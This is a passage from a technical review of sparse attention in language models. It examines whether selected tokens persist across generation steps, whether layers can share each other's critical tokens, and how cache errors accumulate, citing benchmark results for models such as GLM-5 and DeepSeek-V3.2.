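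Cheng and colleagues also use this function to explain raw overlap. They argue that g changes smoothly, so a token that scores well at one distance scores nearly as well one step later. This holds for the slowly turning pairs but not for the fastest, whose contribution changes considerably in a single step. DeepSeek-V3.2 also slows down the slowest pairs with YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts. Cheng and colleagues calculate that this keeps the peaks at large distances high.

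Position alone could produce a raw overlap close to the measured one. Suppose the selected tokens come in runs of neighbours and the whole pattern moves forward by one. A run of two, such as positions 700 and 701, becomes 701 and 702, so position 701 is in both sets. A run of length L keeps (L − 1)/L of its tokens, so runs averaging 1.8 tokens would give an overlap of 0.44 even if the layer kept no token because of its content. Selected tokens do cluster. *Learn from the Past* (Yao and Wang, 2025) kept the top 2% of tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and found that 50 to 80% of them lay within two positions of another, whereas random placement would give less than 10%.

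Copying produces the same pattern because of the content being copied. When a model repeats a function from 30,000 tokens back, the next token it needs always comes right after the one it just copied, so the attended position moves forward by one at each step. Coding tasks involve a lot of copying, and the NVIDIA prompt was a coding task. A high shifted overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that rotary encoding is responsible.

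Cheng and colleagues put the shifted overlap at about 60%, but this number appears only in a diagram that explains the idea, with no breakdown by layer or step. A repeat of the measurement should report raw, shifted and combined overlap for each layer. The first two layers would be especially informative, because high shifted overlap there would mean that their near-zero raw overlap comes from a moving pattern of isolated tokens and not from a fresh choice at each step.

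### Narrow and wide steps

All of these comparisons fix the number of selected tokens, although the number needed may change from step to step. In *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, Dehghankar and Asudeh (May 2026) measured how widely attention spreads at each step of a reasoning trace. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to assign deliveries in seven cities to five days under seven constraints, and recorded 2,000 generated tokens. For every head and step, they counted the fewest tokens that together hold half of the attention weight. They divided this count by the length of the text so far and averaged the result over all heads.

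On average, 3.9% of the tokens held half of the weight. The share ranged from about 2% at the narrowest steps to about 6% at the widest, or roughly 40 to 120 tokens in a text of 2,000. The trace switched between narrow and wide steps every few dozen to few hundred tokens.

Dehghankar and Asudeh printed the text around the four widest and four narrowest steps. The wide steps occur where the model rechecks something from earlier. At one, it has just put two cities on Monday and returns to the rule, hundreds of tokens earlier, that allows at most two per day. At another, it rechecks whether the puzzle allows Friday to be empty. The narrow steps occur where the last few words almost determine the next token, such as the full stop before a new "Subcase" heading or the "'s" in "Let's".

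This pattern is plausible, but the experiment was set up to produce it. The prompt required the model to include at least four passages beginning with words like "Wait" or "Actually" and to write out every calculation. Eight windows from one short trace also can't show how often rechecking and wide attention go together. One of the narrow examples comes immediately before "Wait, no, let me recount".

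Sinks also complicate the measure. A head that gives more than half of its weight to the first token needs only that token to reach 50%, so it counts as extremely narrow. If a few more heads switch from the sink to the text, the average rises, even if none of the active heads reads more widely than before. Wide steps might therefore be steps at which more heads are active. Removing the sinks before computing the measure would distinguish this from active heads reading more widely.

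Either way, the variation can make overlap between steps misleading. At a narrow step, a set of 2,048 tokens contains a few dozen that matter and some 2,000 with hardly any weight, so two narrow steps could share all the important tokens and still have a low overlap. A study should therefore also report how many tokens each step needs to reach a fixed share of the weight.

### The old idea that important tokens stay important

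Early systems for saving memory relied on the assumption that tokens that mattered at earlier steps would keep mattering. Scissorhands, a 2023 system, called this the persistence of importance hypothesis. H2O, from the same year, added up the attention each token had received, kept the tokens with the highest totals and the most recent ones, and permanently deleted the rest.

Deleting tokens fails badly when the question comes at the end. Yang and colleagues report that in 10,000-token needle tests on LongChat-7B, H2O found 3% of the needles with room for 512 tokens. LessIsMore, which keeps the full text in memory and chooses tokens again at each step, found all of them. Nothing prompts the model to attend to the needle while it reads irrelevant text, so the needle's total attention stays low and H2O deletes it before the question arrives.

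Long generation causes a different problem, because the model may need a deleted token again later. In the scheduling puzzle, the rule about two cities per day became important again after hundreds of tokens, when the model had to check a partial solution. A system that had deleted the rule could not have recovered it. Keeping only the beginning and the most recent part of the text does not solve this. When Deshmukh and colleagues limited two models to four sink tokens and a recent window of 30% of the text, neither solved a single AIME-24 problem. Selection errors also build up over a long solution, so a selection method's success on a 20-token answer is weak evidence that it will work on one of 15,000 tokens.

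Han and colleagues followed one head of Llama-3-8B over about 16 generation steps and found that certain tokens, which they call long-term anchors, repeatedly received high weight. The weights at each step also closely resembled those at the step before. Their plot leaves out sinks and nearby text, so those alone don't explain the stability. However, it covers only one head and a very short stretch, and in the NVIDIA data about half of the tokens a layer selects appear to change at each step.

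### Predicting a step's tokens from earlier ones

Newer methods keep the whole text in memory and use past steps only to guess where to look. The method of Yao and Wang, called LFPS, follows tokens at fixed positions and tokens at fixed distances separately. For each head it keeps two tables of scores, V for positions and D for distances, and updates them after every step:

V(i) ← 0.95 · V(i) + w(i) − b

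D(i) ← 0.95 · D(i − 1) + w(i) − b

Here w(i) is the weight the head has just given to position i, and b is half the average weight among the selected tokens. For positions the head didn't select, the last two terms cancel and the score only decays. The D table reads from position i − 1 because a token at the same distance from the query is now one place further on. With a decay of 0.95, a weight counts for half as much after about 14 steps.

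Before the next step, LFPS lists every position with a high score in either table and adds promising neighbours, from one place before to two places after. It then computes exact query-key products only for these positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the list contained 85% of the top-k tokens an exact search would have found, and adding the neighbours raised this by about 3%. This is much higher than the 35 to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the two figures measure different things. LFPS draws on many past steps and on both patterns, it works separately for each head, and its list can be longer than the set it tries to predict.

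High overlap still left a clear gap on retrieval tasks. The table gives average scores with 2% of the tokens selected.

| Method | LongBench | RULER, 4,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 55.6 | 93.2 |
| Exact top 2% | 55.3 | 91.1 |
| LFPS | 54.7 | 81.0 |

Choosing the top 2% of tokens exactly lowered the RULER score by about two points, and predicting them from earlier steps lowered it by ten more. Part of this further drop may come from another shortcut in LFPS, which skips heads that put most of their weight on a sink token. But the main reason is probably that past attention can't predict when a head will first attend to a passage. When a question requires a head to attend to a passage that no recent step has used, the passage has low scores in both tables and may never reach the list. RULER consists largely of such questions.

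EvoSparse, the system by Han and colleagues, addresses this problem by combining attention history with a new search. It scores each token by its heat, a decaying sum of the attention the token has received, and keeps the hottest blocks of text. Heat has the same weakness as the LFPS tables, because a token outside the selection receives no attention and so gains no heat. EvoSparse therefore also uses a few retrieval heads to search the whole text at every step, and adds what they find. Han and colleagues report that EvoSparse consistently did better than TidalDecode and two other systems at the same budget, with the largest advantage at small budgets.

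Cheng and colleagues use the past more cautiously and accept no error. Their algorithm looks up the new scores of the 2,048 tokens selected in the previous step and averages them to guess the score a token needs to be selected. It adjusts this guess until between 2,048 and 6,144 tokens in the whole text exceed it, then picks the exact top 2,048 from those. Old tokens that no longer belong in the selection make the first guess worse but can't change the result. The algorithm made the selection 1.94 times as fast in layers 20 to 60 and reduced the time per generated token by up to 7.5% at 100,000 tokens. Basing the first guess on random positions still made the selection 1.44 times as fast, so nearly half of the gain came from the design of the algorithm rather than from stability in what the model attends to.

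## Testing whether one layer's critical tokens will serve another

Overlap and mass coverage measure how similar two layers' critical tokens are, but not whether one layer could work with the other's. The direct test is to make one layer use another layer's critical tokens and measure how much worse the model performs.

### Measuring the ceiling first

Restricting a layer to another layer's critical tokens changes two things at once, because the layer attends to fewer tokens and a different layer chose them. To separate the two effects, a researcher first computes dense attention and then lets every layer attend only to its own exact top k tokens. This saves no time, but other ways of choosing k tokens are unlikely to beat its score by much. Any further loss when layers use another layer's tokens comes from that substitution.

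The finding by Deshmukh and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B needs only a few per cent of the tokens is such a ceiling. They give the share as 2.5% in the text but 5% in the plot's caption. They tested the model on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and these texts are short. On the longer RULER tasks, using only the exact top 2% of tokens lowered the same model's score by about two points in Yao and Wang's tests, so a study should measure the ceiling on the task it uses to test reuse.

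Deshmukh and colleagues' ceiling tests cover only question answering. On AIME-24, their system lowered a reasoning model's score by 2.5 points, and it is unclear how much of that loss comes from keeping only 10% of the tokens and how much from taking them from another layer. Keeping 20% brought accuracy very close to dense attention, but keeping more tokens would help whichever was the cause.

The score with no selection by content is also useful as a lower reference point. The same group ran Llama-3.1-8B on LongBench with only four sink tokens and the latest 30% of the text. The average fell from 45.9 to 33.4 and the score on synthetic retrieval tasks from 34.8 to 12.0, while code completion stayed at 59.9. Tasks that can be solved from recent text can't show whether tokens borrowed from another layer work, so a good average on a mixed benchmark may hide a failure on the few tasks that need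 distant text.

### Choosing which layers select

The result of a reuse test also depends on which layers select tokens. With 12 selecting layers out of 47, there are about 13 billion possible arrangements, even if the first layer always selects. The earlier systems TidalDecode, OmniKV and LessIsMore use layers picked by hand, and someone has to pick them again for every new model.

Deshmukh and colleagues automated the choice with dynamic programming on the agreement matrix. Let S(i, l) be the mass coverage when layer l uses layer i's tokens. The best total for all layers before layer j, with m selecting layers, is

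D(m, j) = maxᵢ [ D(m − 1, i) + S(i, i) + S(i, i + 1) + … + S(i, j − 1) ]

where i is the last selecting layer before j. The algorithm solves the small cases first and reuses their answers, so it never has to list the arrangements. In the earlier example with four layers and two similar pairs, selecting at layers 1 and 3 gives 1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 3.5. Selecting at layers 1 and 2 gives 2.5, and at layers 1 and 4 it gives 3.0.

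They also weighted each entry by how much attention changes the token vectors in layer l, so a poor match counts for less in layers where attention changes them little. For Llama-3.1-8B the algorithm chose layers 0, 2, 8, 13 and 14. All 17 layers above layer 14 then reuse its tokens, although agreement falls with distance. For the 36-layer Qwen3-8B the algorithm chose layers 0, 2, 7, 14 and 23.

Bai and colleagues tried a similar search on their 30-billion-parameter model with indexers, and it failed. They measured how much each layer's attention output changed when the layer used an earlier layer's selection, then found the arrangement with the highest total similarity. Half the layers kept their indexers. On three long-context tests, the model averaged 54.0 with all its indexers, 50.7 when every second layer kept its indexer, and 49.8 with the arrangement the search found.

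Their successful method measures the effect on the model's predictions:

1. Start with every layer selecting its own tokens.
2. Make one layer reuse the selection of the nearest selecting layer before it, and measure the prediction loss on a fixed set of texts. Do this for each selecting layer in turn, except the first.
3. Keep the change that gives the lowest loss.
4. Repeat until the chosen number of layers reuse selections.

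A complete search of a 47-layer model takes 1,081 runs over the calibration texts. The search is greedy and never reverses a decision, so it can miss the best arrangement. With half the indexers, it still brought the average on the same three tests back to 54.0. The first 20 or so layers were easy to convert, and the loss rose sharply after about 35. Results were stable across different calibration texts, so the order seems to be a property of the model.

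Bai and colleagues attribute the similarity search's failure to errors that spread through later layers. A token set borrowed from another layer can give a layer almost the right output but lack a few tokens that later layers need. Early layers are the most sensitive because their errors pass through the most layers. The greedy search's groups also only partly matched the blocks in the overlap matrix.

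Dynamic programming may still work for Deshmukh and colleagues because they used the worst query in each prompt, weighted the layers, and kept 10% of the text, whereas Bai and colleagues kept 2,048 tokens of up to 168,000. But the accuracy results from Deshmukh and colleagues compare complete systems, so they don't show that the algorithm chose better layers than even spacing would have.

### Reuse without retraining

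Bai and colleagues compared even spacing with the greedy search at three levels of reuse, without changing the model's weights. The long-context score averages five benchmarks, and the other score averages four tests of reasoning, science, coding and instruction following.

| Layers that select | Arrangement | Long-context average | General and reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 50.2 | 74.6 |
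| Half | Evenly spaced | 47.4 | 74.3 |
| Half | Searched | 50.3 | 74.4 |
| A quarter | Evenly spaced | 43.0 | 73.8 |
| A quarter | Searched | 49.9 | 74.9 |
| An eighth | Evenly spaced | 35.3 | 70.0 |
| An eighth | Searched | 46.1 | 73.7 |

When a quarter of the layers select critical tokens, the choice of layers changes the score on long texts by 6.9 points. With the layers chosen by search, the model reads a 200,000-token prompt in 10.7 seconds instead of 19.5 and scores 0.3 points lower. When only an eighth of the layers select tokens, even the layers chosen by search lower the score by about four points.

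The second average barely changes until reuse becomes extreme. Its tests have short prompts, so 2,048 tokens cover much of the text, and a set taken from another layer is likely to contain the tokens the borrowing layer needs. Testing reuse only on mathematics problems would have missed nearly all of the damage.

GLM-5 shows the same pattern. It averaged 78.4 over the five long-context tests with every indexer. When only a quarter of the layers selected tokens, it averaged 72.7 with even spacing and 78.0 with the searched arrangement. More than 60% of the loss with even spacing came from GraphWalks, where the score fell from 92.7 to 74.9, while the RULER score fell only from 97.7 to 96.2. In GraphWalks the model has to trace several particular links through a graph described in the prompt, and missing one can make the answer wrong.

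### Agreement does not predict the cost of reuse

Dilbaz and colleagues and Wang, Pan and colleagues (*LatentIndex*, October 2026) have also tested reuse, with one layer in four selecting the tokens. The table shows their RULER scores next to the overlap between neighbouring layers. The overlaps come from different texts, and the studies used different versions of RULER, so only comparisons within a row are exact.

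| Study and model | Overlap of neighbouring layers | Every layer selects | One layer in four selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 30-billion-parameter model | 0.7 to 1.0 | 87.9 | 79.2 |
| Wang, Pan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 0.59 | 96.5 | 96.4 |
| Dilbaz and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 0.59 | 97.5 | 96.6 |
| Bai and colleagues, GLM-5 | about 0.41 | 97.7 | 96.2 |
| Wang, Pan and colleagues, GLM-5 | about 0.41 | 97.5 | 95.9 |
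| Dilbaz and colleagues, GLM-5 | about 0.41 | 94.1 | 94.8 |

The model whose layers agree most lost the most. If overlap measured how well layers can share critical tokens, that model should have lost the least. One possible reason is that larger models have more heads and layers that can retrieve the same fact, so losing some of them does less harm, but three models are too few to test this guess.

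Dilbaz and colleagues' results look better than the others partly because their layers reused selections only during generation. The model ran its indexers as usual while reading the prompt. They report that reusing selections during prompt reading corrupts the model's encoding of the text when few layers select and the context is long. Their benchmarks have short answers, so reuse affected only a small part of the computation. Under these easier conditions, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both stayed within about three percent of normal even when only one layer in eight selected tokens. GLM-5 collapsed at one in 16, where its RULER score fell 61% and it found no needles, and DeepSeek-V3.2 collapsed at one in 32.

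Dilbaz and colleagues' own method tests sharing between neighbouring layers more directly. Every layer after the first uses the tokens that the previous layer's indexer selected, and passes its own selection on to the next layer. Scores for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 stayed within 1% of normal on LongBench and LongBench v2. On RULER, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2.1% and GLM-5 gained 2.3%. In GLM-5, a neighbour's selection lacks about 1,200 of the 2,048 tokens that a layer would have selected itself, so the layer could do without more than half of its own selection during generation.

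### Training a model to share

Bai and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter model to reuse selections. Normally each indexer learns to match the attention of its own layer. In the new training, a selecting layer's indexer learns to match the attention of all the layers it serves. The loss averages the usual distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, over those layers:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Σₛ pⱼ(s) log( pⱼ(s) / q(s) )

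Here pⱼ(s) is layer j's attention to token s, averaged over its heads, q(s) is the indexer's prediction, and n is the number of layers served. The logarithm splits into a part without q, which training can't change, and −pⱼ(s) log q(s). The second part is linear in pⱼ, so averaging the losses trains the indexer the same way as using the n layers' average attention as the target. If one layer gives a token a weight of 0.2 and three others give it none, the target is 0.05, which is still very high for a single token in a long text.

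| Training and arrangement | Long-context average |
|---|---|
| Every layer selects | 51.0 |
| Half select, evenly spaced | 51.6 |
| Half select, searched arrangement | 50.6 |
| Half select, evenly spaced, indexers trained only on their own layers | 49.8 |
| A quarter select, evenly spaced | 50.6 |

After training, even spacing was enough. At a quarter, it lowered the score by 0.4 points, compared with 7.2 without training. Differences of about a point in this table may be noise, since the models sampled their answers at random and the results have no error bars.

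The fourth row suggests that part of the improvement comes from the rest of the model. In that row the indexers got no training for sharing, yet the loss was 1.2 points when half the layers selected tokens, compared with 2.8 in the untrained model. The reusing layers had probably learned to work with the tokens they received.

Dilbaz and colleagues separated these effects by training only the indexers, about 0.5% of the parameters, for 300 steps on government reports. For GLM-5 with one selecting layer in 16, this reduced the loss on RULER from 61% to 7.4%, and the model found every needle again. The frozen layers could therefore work almost as well with a selection shared across 16 layers as with their own, provided the indexer chose it for all of them. The collapse before training came from using a selection that suited one layer, even though a common set existed.

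### Sharing a representation while choosing separately

LatentIndex, the method of Wang, Pan and colleagues, shows how much is lost when layers can't choose for themselves. It puts layers in groups of four and stores one short vector c(s) per earlier token, computed from the token's vector as it enters the group's first layer. Each layer ℓ approximates its own indexer key for that token as

kℓ(s) ≈ Dℓ c(s) + bℓ

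where Dℓ is a small matrix and bℓ a vector, both belonging to that layer. The match between the layer's query q and the key is then

q · kℓ(s) ≈ (Dℓᵀq) · c(s) + q · bℓ

so the layer transforms its query once and compares it with the shared vectors directly. Wang, Pan and colleagues fitted the matrices by regression on 655,360 tokens of text and did not retrain the model. Each layer still scores the whole text and selects its own 2,048 tokens, so the method saves storage and little computation.

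They measured quality as mass coverage, which they call recall, computing it for each head and averaging over all heads. This is stricter than measuring coverage for a whole layer, because a retrieval head counts as much as any other. The table shows results at 128,000 tokens.

| Method | Coverage, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Coverage, GLM-5 | RULER, DeepSeek-V3.2 | RULER, GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own indexer in every layer | 90.00 | 94.30 | 94.30 | 96.74 |
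| LatentIndex | 88.34 | 93.12 | 94.22 | 96.81 |
| One selection for four layers | 85.06 | 91.55 | 93.59 | 90.15 |

LatentIndex's gain over reuse is 3.28 points in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.57 in GLM-5. At 4,000 tokens, the gains are 0.35 and 0.16, because the 2,048 selected tokens are then about half the text. These averages include the selecting layers, which lose nothing under reuse. In DeepSeek-V3.2 at 128,000 tokens, the reusing layers lost 6.69 points on average, and LatentIndex reduced that loss to 1.81. Layers in the same group therefore need different tokens, though the difference amounts to about a fifteenth of the attention mass being measured.

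DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more coverage than GLM-5 under reuse (4.9 points versus 2.8), but its RULER score fell by only 0.7 points, while GLM-5's fell by 6.6. So even coverage per head predicts accuracy poorly. GLM-5 may have lost a few tokens that were critical to its answers, which would barely change an average over heads and queries.

LatentIndex also provides evidence on why neighbouring layers disagree. All four layers in a group use the earlier tokens' vectors from the group's first layer, so the method ignores most of what the group adds to those vectors. It still recovers about 73% of the coverage that layers lose when they reuse another layer's critical tokens. This suggests that most of the disagreement comes from the layers' own queries and matrices rather than from changes to the earlier tokens. The evidence is indirect, however, because the fitted matrices can account for changes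 that follow a regular pattern.

In a faster version, the first layer proposes 8,192 candidates and each of the other three selects its own 2,048 from them. For DeepSeek-V3.2, coverage averaged over texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens was 93.2, compared with 93.5 for the full method and 91.5 for reuse. Most of the tokens critical to a later layer are therefore among the first layer's top 8,192, even when they miss its top 2,048. At the two shortest lengths, though, the candidates include nearly the whole text, which inflates the average.

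### Which released models reuse selections

Z.ai's page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* confirms that GLM-5.2 shares one indexer among every four layers and reports that this cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai introduced the sharing in the middle of training, on texts of 128,000 tokens. Raschka notes a few exceptions to the pattern in the first layers.

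DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three kinds of layer. A "Full" layer creates stored keys and values and selects from them. A "Reindex" layer reuses the stored keys and values but selects again with its own queries, much as in LatentIndex. A "Reuse" layer reuses the selection as well. Of the model's 40 layers, 38 attend to distant text. According to LMSYS (2026), the group behind the SGLang software for running models, eight of these each select up to 512 compressed positions per query, and the other 30 reuse the latest selection.

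Every layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also keeps its own window of recent tokens, so the shared selection only has to supply distant text. DeepSeek trained the model with sparse attention from the start, so its layers never came to depend on separate selections. The model outperforms its predecessor, but its size, training data and architecture also changed, so we can't tell from the improvement how much reusing selections hurts performance.

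### Errors that build up during generation

A layer that misses a token produces a slightly wrong output, and later layers compute their keys and values from that output. Those keys and values stay in the cache, so the error can affect every later generation step. Guan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention with Entropy-Triggered KV Refresh*, call this inherited error, as distinct from local error, which comes from attending to too few tokens at the current step.

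The experiments ran Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems using Quest, a method that splits the text into pages of 64 tokens and lets each head pick pages by an estimated score. The budget was 448 tokens. The first test compared Quest's predictions with those of dense attention at every step of a fixed solution written with dense attention. The predictions differed most where the model was uncertain, as measured by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and 0.5 for an 80–20 split between two tokens.

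They then generated solutions with dense attention, switching to sparse attention only at steps where the entropy was at least 0.5, about 15% of the total. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 71.7%. Switching at the same number of randomly chosen steps lowered it only to 81.1%. After each switch they discarded the sparse results except for the chosen token, so the loss in accuracy came from choosing a different token at high-entropy steps.

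To separate the two kinds of error, they varied the current step and the cache independently at those uncertain steps:

| Keys and values of the text generated so far | Dense attention at the step | Sparse attention at the step |
|---|---|---|
| Computed with dense attention | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Computed with sparse attention | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Inherited error alone lowered the score by 8.0 points, and local error alone lowered it by 1.2. The simplest reuse test swaps a layer's tokens for one step on a clean cache, so it mainly measures local error, the smaller part of the damage. The same applies to the coverage figures of Wang, Pan and colleagues, who measured them on text that the model had processed with its own selections. Dilbaz and colleagues' warning about reuse during prompt reading is also consistent with this result, since errors in the prompt's keys and values affect the whole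 answer.

Guan and colleagues corrected the cache during generation. When the entropy reaches a threshold, the model reprocesses all tokens generated since the last correction with dense attention, replaces their keys and values, and then picks the next token. On the full test, this raised accuracy from 67.0% to 83.9%, compared with 86.3% for dense attention. It took about 390 corrections per solution, or one every 18 tokens. Correcting at uncertain steps worked better than correcting at fixed intervals, including with TidalDecode, which, unlike Quest, passes selections between layers.

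In long solutions, the damage affects length as well as correctness. Without correction, the average solution grew from 5,413 to 13,274 tokens. In a smaller model, corrections fixed 90 answers that Quest had got wrong, 88 of which had hit the length limit. In one of them, the model found the right answer early and then kept rechecking it. Deshmukh and colleagues saw a smaller increase on AIME-24, where solutions generated with 10% of the tokens were 29% longer in one model and 10% longer in the other. A reuse test should therefore report solution length.

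Errors build up much less with budgets larger than 448 tokens. On 87 problems with long solutions, Quest solved 8 with 448 tokens and 63 with 2,048, while dense attention solved 66. Bai and colleagues found no loss on competition mathematics when a quarter of the layers selected tokens. Their model had already trained with sparse attention and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Accumulated error seems most serious for models that trained with dense attention and have a small token budget per step.

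### What success at reuse proves

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were trained to share tokens across layers. Their quality shows that a model can work with shared tokens, but it is no evidence that the layers of a dense model would pick the same tokens on their own.

Success without retraining shows only that a layer can do without whatever the borrowed set lacks, on the tasks tested. The missing tokens may have tiny weights, or the layer may contribute little, as Deshmukh and colleagues' weights suggest for the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B. A selecting layer may also have already fetched the fact and written it into the current token's vector, where later layers can use it without attending to the passage again. Reuse would then succeed because the later layers don't need the passage, and one layer's critical tokens would be little evidence of what the others attend to.

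A failed test can mean either that the layers need different tokens or that the selecting layer chose badly for the others. Training only the indexers, as Dilbaz and colleagues did, distinguishes these explanations.

A stricter test would change one layer at a time, with the weights frozen and dense attention in every other layer. It would run that layer with each of four token sets of the same size: its own top tokens, an earlier layer's top tokens, the attention sinks and recent tokens plus random distant ones, and the earlier layer's set without the passage that holds the answer. If the set with random tokens works as well as the earlier layer's set, the layer doesn't need distant text for that task, and its success with the earlier layer's tokens isn't evidence that the two layers need the same ones. If removing the passage from the earlier layer's set lowers the probability of the correct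 answer, the layer uses that passage, and the earlier layer's selection supplied it.
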